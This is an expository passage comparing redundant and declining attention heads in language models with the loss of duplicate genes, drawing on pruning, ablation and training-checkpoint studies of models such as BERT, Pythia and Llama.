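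If the hypothesis is right, a backup could be useful even if no component is ever switched off. The primaries probably handle some sentences better than others, and a later head that compensates for them would reduce the loss on the sentences they handle badly. The primaries' failures on those sentences would correspond to the developmental failures that can preserve a redundant gene. This seems the most promising explanation, because it accounts for both the backups' survival and their response to ablation. It also fits their small contributions in the intact model, which could be averages over sentences where they are useful to different degrees. However, it cannot explain heads 9.0 and 9.7, which cannot respond to the primaries at all. It also predicts that the other backups contribute most in the sentences where the primaries contribute least, which researchers could check without ablating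 anything.

### How backups might develop

These four studies of backups and self-repair examined finished models, so they do not show how the backups developed. Dahiya and Blondin followed the same task through training in Pythia models, but tracked the copying and suppression of the repeated name rather than the backups.

At least three histories are possible. The eleven heads may all have begun to move names at about the same time, with three of them becoming dominant, much as the stronger head did in the two-head calculation. The backups may have learned to move names only after the primaries had, to correct the primaries' mistakes. Or the backups may have learned to move names in other kinds of text and never had a large role in these sentences.

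Ablating the primaries and backups separately and together at successive checkpoints would help distinguish these histories. If the heads began as equals, the primaries and backups should make similar contributions at an early checkpoint, and ablating both groups together should already do more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. If the backups came later, that excess damage should appear only after the primaries have matured. A steady fall in the excess damage at later checkpoints would suggest that training is slowly removing the backups.

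## Pruned heads and heads that lose their function

An engineer can prune a head after training, or training itself can weaken the head until it loses its function. Only this weakening resembles the loss of a duplicate gene. Pruning is closer to a knockout experiment, since a researcher picks the target, but it still gives an idea of how many heads a model can do without, and so how many could decline without much harm.

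### Pruning without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned attention heads from two models. One was BERT, with 144 heads, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other was a transformer that translated English into French, with an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. The encoder and decoder had 96 attention heads each, and another 96 let the decoder read the encoder's output.

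Michel and colleagues first set the output of one head at a time to zero. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads made a significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in four of those cases quality improved. In most layers, keeping only the best head did little harm. The clearest exception was the last encoder-decoder attention layer, where keeping only one head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.6 points.

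To prune heads across the whole model, they multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 in the intact model, and measured how sensitive the loss L was to it:

importance of head h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|.

The absolute value matters because a head may help on some examples and hurt on others, and without it these effects would cancel. They then removed heads without retraining, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance dropped noticeably, but beyond that it fell sharply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60%, so the share of removable heads depends partly on the task.

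Sagitova and colleagues found a simple version of this dependence in their solvable model. The number of heads they could prune without much loss was close to the total minus the number of hidden directions in the signal, which leaves about one head per direction. With 12 heads and four directions, about eight would be surplus.

### When two heads cover for each other

An importance score of this kind can be badly wrong about heads that do the same job. In the earlier example of a dormant backup, the right name's lead was q + (1 − q)b, where q and b are 1 when the primary and the backup work. The slope of this formula is 1 − b with respect to q and 1 − q with respect to b. When both heads work, both slopes are zero, so both heads look unimportant and an engineer who relies on the ranking would remove them early. The lead would then drop from 1 to 0. Testing each head by removing it alone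 is misleading in the same way, because the other head keeps the lead at 1.

Recalculating the scores after each removal solves the problem in this example. Once the primary is removed, the backup's slope is 1 and the engineer would keep it. But this takes a lot of computation in a large model. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) compromises by removing a batch of heads, measuring perplexity again and then choosing the next batch. Two heads that cover for each other could still be removed in the same batch.

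This could explain part of the sharp drop that Michel and colleagues saw, if the first removals eliminated the heads that were compensating for others. However, they removed the least important heads first, so later removals would have done more harm even if no head compensated for another.

### Pruning while training continues

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the model adapt while they pruned it. They gave each head in a trained translation model a gate that multiplies its output, then continued training with a new objective:

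translation loss + c × expected number of open gates.

The gates varied randomly during training, which pushed each one towards fully open or fully closed. Raising the charge c closed more of them.

This per-head penalty favours having one head do a job instead of two. The penalty is 2c for two open heads and c for one, however much each contributes. In the two-weight example, weight decay gave the same penalty whether one head did the job or two shared it. The per-head penalty is more like the running cost in Seoane's model of duplicated neurons.

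Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. Pruning 44 of 48 in a second model, trained on film subtitles, lowered its score by 0.25. Before pruning, they had identified heads with three kinds of function. Some attended to the word next to the current one, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Several heads seemed to track the same grammatical relation. The subtitle model still had all of these functions when 17 heads were left.

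As heads were pruned, the remaining ones began to combine functions. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words also started to track grammatical relations. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder, so the functions could not move there. This is the reverse of subfunctionalization, because functions that had been spread over several heads came together in one. The remaining heads can adjust because the gates close during training. A gene would rarely have time to do the same, because losing the only copy that performs an essential function kills the organism before another gene can take over.

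Retraining seems to account for much of the difference between the two studies. When Michel and colleagues kept about 20% of the heads in the encoder or decoder without retraining, the score fell from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept 21% of their encoder heads, with retraining, and lost almost nothing. The comparison is rough, since the languages and the ways of choosing heads also differed, but it suggests that many of the 38 heads Voita and colleagues removed had been useful, and that the remaining heads learned to do their work during retraining. The number of heads an engineer can remove with retraining is therefore a poor estimate of how many were redundant.

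Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same small numbers of heads in the same layers. These are the BLEU scores for English–Russian when they pruned all three types of head.

| Heads left, out of 144 | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

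A model that loses some of its heads does better than one built with the smaller number from the start. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important functions when a model starts with few of them. This is consistent with what Singh and colleagues found in a small transformer, where extra induction heads sped up learning even though the trained model hardly needed them.

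### Models whose heads share keys and values

Many recent language models save memory by letting several heads use the same keys and values. *QK-Wanda* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 sets of queries but eight sets of keys and values, so each of the eight serves four heads. Deleting a key weight therefore affects four heads, while deleting a query weight affects one.

Engineers therefore have to decide whether to prune heads that share keys and values individually or as a group. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) prunes heads individually and deletes the shared keys and values only after removing every head that uses them. *Prune, Update and Trim* removes the whole group at once. The shared weights resemble a stretch of a gene that several functions depend on. As long as one head in the group is useful, the gradient maintains keys and values that the others could use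 too, so a head can decline independently only through its queries and its output matrix.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned four models of this kind without retraining them. They removed the heads that gave the most attention to the first token of the text. The table gives the results before and after pruning. The average covers eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge.

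| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 59.7 → 59.4 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 70.1 → 69.0 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 → 69.4 | 74.1 → 71.1 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 → 63.1 | 65.3 → 52.4 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowers average accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing a quarter lowers it by two to four. The drop varies by task. In Llama, accuracy fell by 13 points on MMLU but by only about one point on easy science questions and on questions about everyday physical situations. Perplexity worsened most, rising to more than two and a half times its original value. As in Singh and colleagues' small model, accuracy makes heads look more redundant than they are. Here, this happens because accuracy falls only when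 the model scores a wrong option above the right one.

The choice of test also affects which heads seem dispensable. Another method, which uses weights and activations to choose what to remove, left Llama with a much better perplexity of 10.8, but its average accuracy was 57.2% and it scored only 34.4% on MMLU. Neither method found a quarter of the model that could be removed without worsening either perplexity or accuracy.

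### Heads that attend to an empty token

In Sagitova and colleagues' model, surplus heads did harm because they had to attend to something and so passed on noise. Language models can avoid this because their input usually begins with a marker that has no meaning of its own, and many heads put most of their attention there.

Sok and colleagues score each head by its average attention to this first token. When they ablated heads one at a time, removing a high-scoring head hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, while removing some low-scoring heads did affect it. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the later layers. The score was a less reliable guide in the early layers of Llama, where ablating heads with fairly high scores sometimes lowered accuracy.

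*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) suggests how this pattern develops. As the language model OLMo-7B trained, heads began to attend to the first token while that token's value vectors became unusually small. The paper argues that the two changes reinforce each other. The smaller the value vector, the less the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to that token.

Some of these heads, though they can look like dead genes, are active on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a head in Llama-2-7B that attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but not in GitHub code. It resembles a gene that is silent in one tissue and necessary in another. Michel and colleagues did find that the heads that mattered most on one set of texts also tended to matter on another, but the correlation was far from perfect.

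*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) argues for a stricter definition of inactivity, based on a head's value vectors and outputs as well as its attention. The paper tests inactive heads by removing them all together, which would reveal any that compensate for one another.

Even a head that is inactive on every text may never have had a function. Evidence that a head lost its function therefore has to come from training checkpoints, not from finished models like those Sok and colleagues studied.

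### Two heads that disambiguate words

Michel and colleagues found an early sign that heads become unequal during training when they pruned a small German–English model after each pass through the training data. After the first and second passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score. The important heads may simply have improved, so this result does not show that any head got worse.

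In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed individual heads more closely. They studied how Pythia models interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured how far apart the model's vectors for the noun were, then checked how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. At the end of training, distances from the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, while those from a model with 410 million explained 52%.

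The smallest model had come close to its final score by step 2,000 of 143,000. Heads 1 and 2 in its third layer began to attend from the noun to the word before it at about the same time. Rivière and Trott ablated each head at successive checkpoints by zeroing its query and key matrices, so that it could no longer attend selectively. Ablating head 1 did more harm early in training, and ablating head 2 did more harm later. Ablating both lowered the score more consistently throughout training. Ablating two other heads in the same layer, as a control, did less damage.

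Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton", a term they describe as preliminary. The two heads are not interchangeable. When the researchers inserted words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly" while head 2 attended to "of". Head 2, which became more important later, therefore seems to simply attend to the previous word, and that is enough for the original sentences. Its increased importance does not show that it took over everything head 1 could do.

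The falling effect of ablating head 1 also doesn't prove that the head decayed. Head 1 may still be able to do the job, with head 2 now compensating when head 1 is ablated. If head 1 has decayed, ablating both heads late in training should do no more harm than ablating head 2 alone.

In the larger model, ablating the most promising heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, and no effect in the layer that gave the best score. This model has 384 heads instead of 24. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads' functions overlap, much as relatives in a large gene family can compensate for a missing pair. They also tracked attention in nine more training runs of the smallest model. The improvement came at almost the same time in all of them, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth layer in the others.

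### An agreement circuit that shrinks

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a head losing its function. It examines how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The models learned this within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The one-billion-parameter model was 99% accurate at that point and 95% accurate at the end, but the components responsible for the choice kept changing.

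Yao and colleagues gave each head two scores. The first is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the head's output with an average. The second is how far the preference shifts towards the other verb when they insert the head's output from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject. The table gives the lower score for each of the three main heads in the billion-parameter model. The first number in each head's name is its layer.

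| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Head 15.7 went from the most important head to contributing almost nothing, while head 13.7 did the opposite. The three scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, but their sum stayed between about 77% and 87% from step 5,000 onwards. As in the two-head calculation, the total was fairly stable while each head's share changed.

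The neurons that record whether the subject is singular or plural changed less than the heads did. Of the 21 neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding group at the end. Most of the important neurons acted through head 15.7 early in training and through head 13.7 later.

The number of neurons needed to account for half of the effect also fell, from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end. Yao and colleagues call this sparsification. It does not necessarily mean that more than 500 neurons lost their function, because the number would also fall if a few neurons became much stronger.

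They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of the model with 410 million parameters. In eight runs, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 to 6–58. The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training, and their numbers rose again at exactly those points. One kept its ability to choose the right verb, but its final group included none of the 12 neurons from its earlier group. The other lost much of the ability, relearned it and ended with 255 neurons, only one of which came from the previous group of 35.

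In four of the ten runs, the head that led at step 2,000 also led at the end. In three runs, the final leader was in an earlier layer, in two it was in a later layer, and in one it was another head in the same layer.

### How this compares with gene loss

Random mutations disable spare genes, but Yao and colleagues do not know what causes heads to decline. They suggest that the first circuit forms by chance from whatever features are useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialized one. Weight decay could weaken a head once another performs the same function, and the two-head calculation with three weights per head shows how a head with a small lead can completely displace the other. In that calculation the stronger head wins, but head 13.7 won after starting far behind, so it must have had some advantage that the calculation leaves out. That advantage may be its position, since neurons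 in the last two layers can use its output. But position cannot be the general explanation, because in some runs the lead moved to a later layer.

This case also differs from the loss of a spare gene, which can happen without any change in the duplicate. The second head improved as the first declined, which is more like an unrelated gene gradually taking over a function.

It is also unclear whether the change is neutral. It is nearly neutral for verb choice, because the model performed about as well with either head in the main role. But training depends on the loss on all text, and the new arrangement may have lowered that loss or freed head 15.7 for another function. For the change to be neutral in the genetic sense, the gradient would have to favor neither head, so that only noise determined which one took the main role. The different outcomes across training runs could come from such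 noise, but they could also come from random differences in the starting weights.

A head's decline should be easier to reverse than the loss of a gene, provided that the head's weights have not reached exactly zero. In the two-weight calculation, if the stronger head disappears after the weaker one's contribution b has shrunk, b grows at the rate 2b(0.9 − b). It takes 1.2 units of time to reach half its final value from 0.1, and 3.8 from 0.001, so a head that is 100 times weaker needs only about three times as long to recover. A deleted gene cannot recover, and a disabled one needs a rare mutation to repair it. The training run that relearned agreement shows that a model can recover an ability, but the model did so with almost entirely different neurons.

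For the same reason, head 15.7 may not have lost its ability permanently, or even at all. It could now be a backup for head 13.7, and only ablating both heads would reveal this.

A half-life calculated for a head does not mean the same thing as one for genes. Between steps 8,000 and 18,000, the score of head 15.7 fell at a rate that would halve it every 12,000 steps. This halving time rose to 21,000 steps between steps 18,000 and 50,000, and to 83,000 steps after that, so a constant half-life does not describe the decline. The learning rate usually falls during training, which would slow all changes and might explain part of this slowdown.

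The half-life of duplicate genes is the time in which half of a large set of pairs lose a copy, not the time one gene takes to lose its function. A comparable figure for heads would require many heads or many training runs. The leading head for agreement kept its lead over 141,000 steps in four of 11 runs, including the billion-parameter model. If leaders were replaced at a constant rate, half would be replaced in about 97,000 steps. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few runs. A head that loses the lead may also still perform part of the function. A proper measurement would follow every head that once had a given function through many runs, and count a head as lost only when joint ablations showed that it could no longer compensate for the others.
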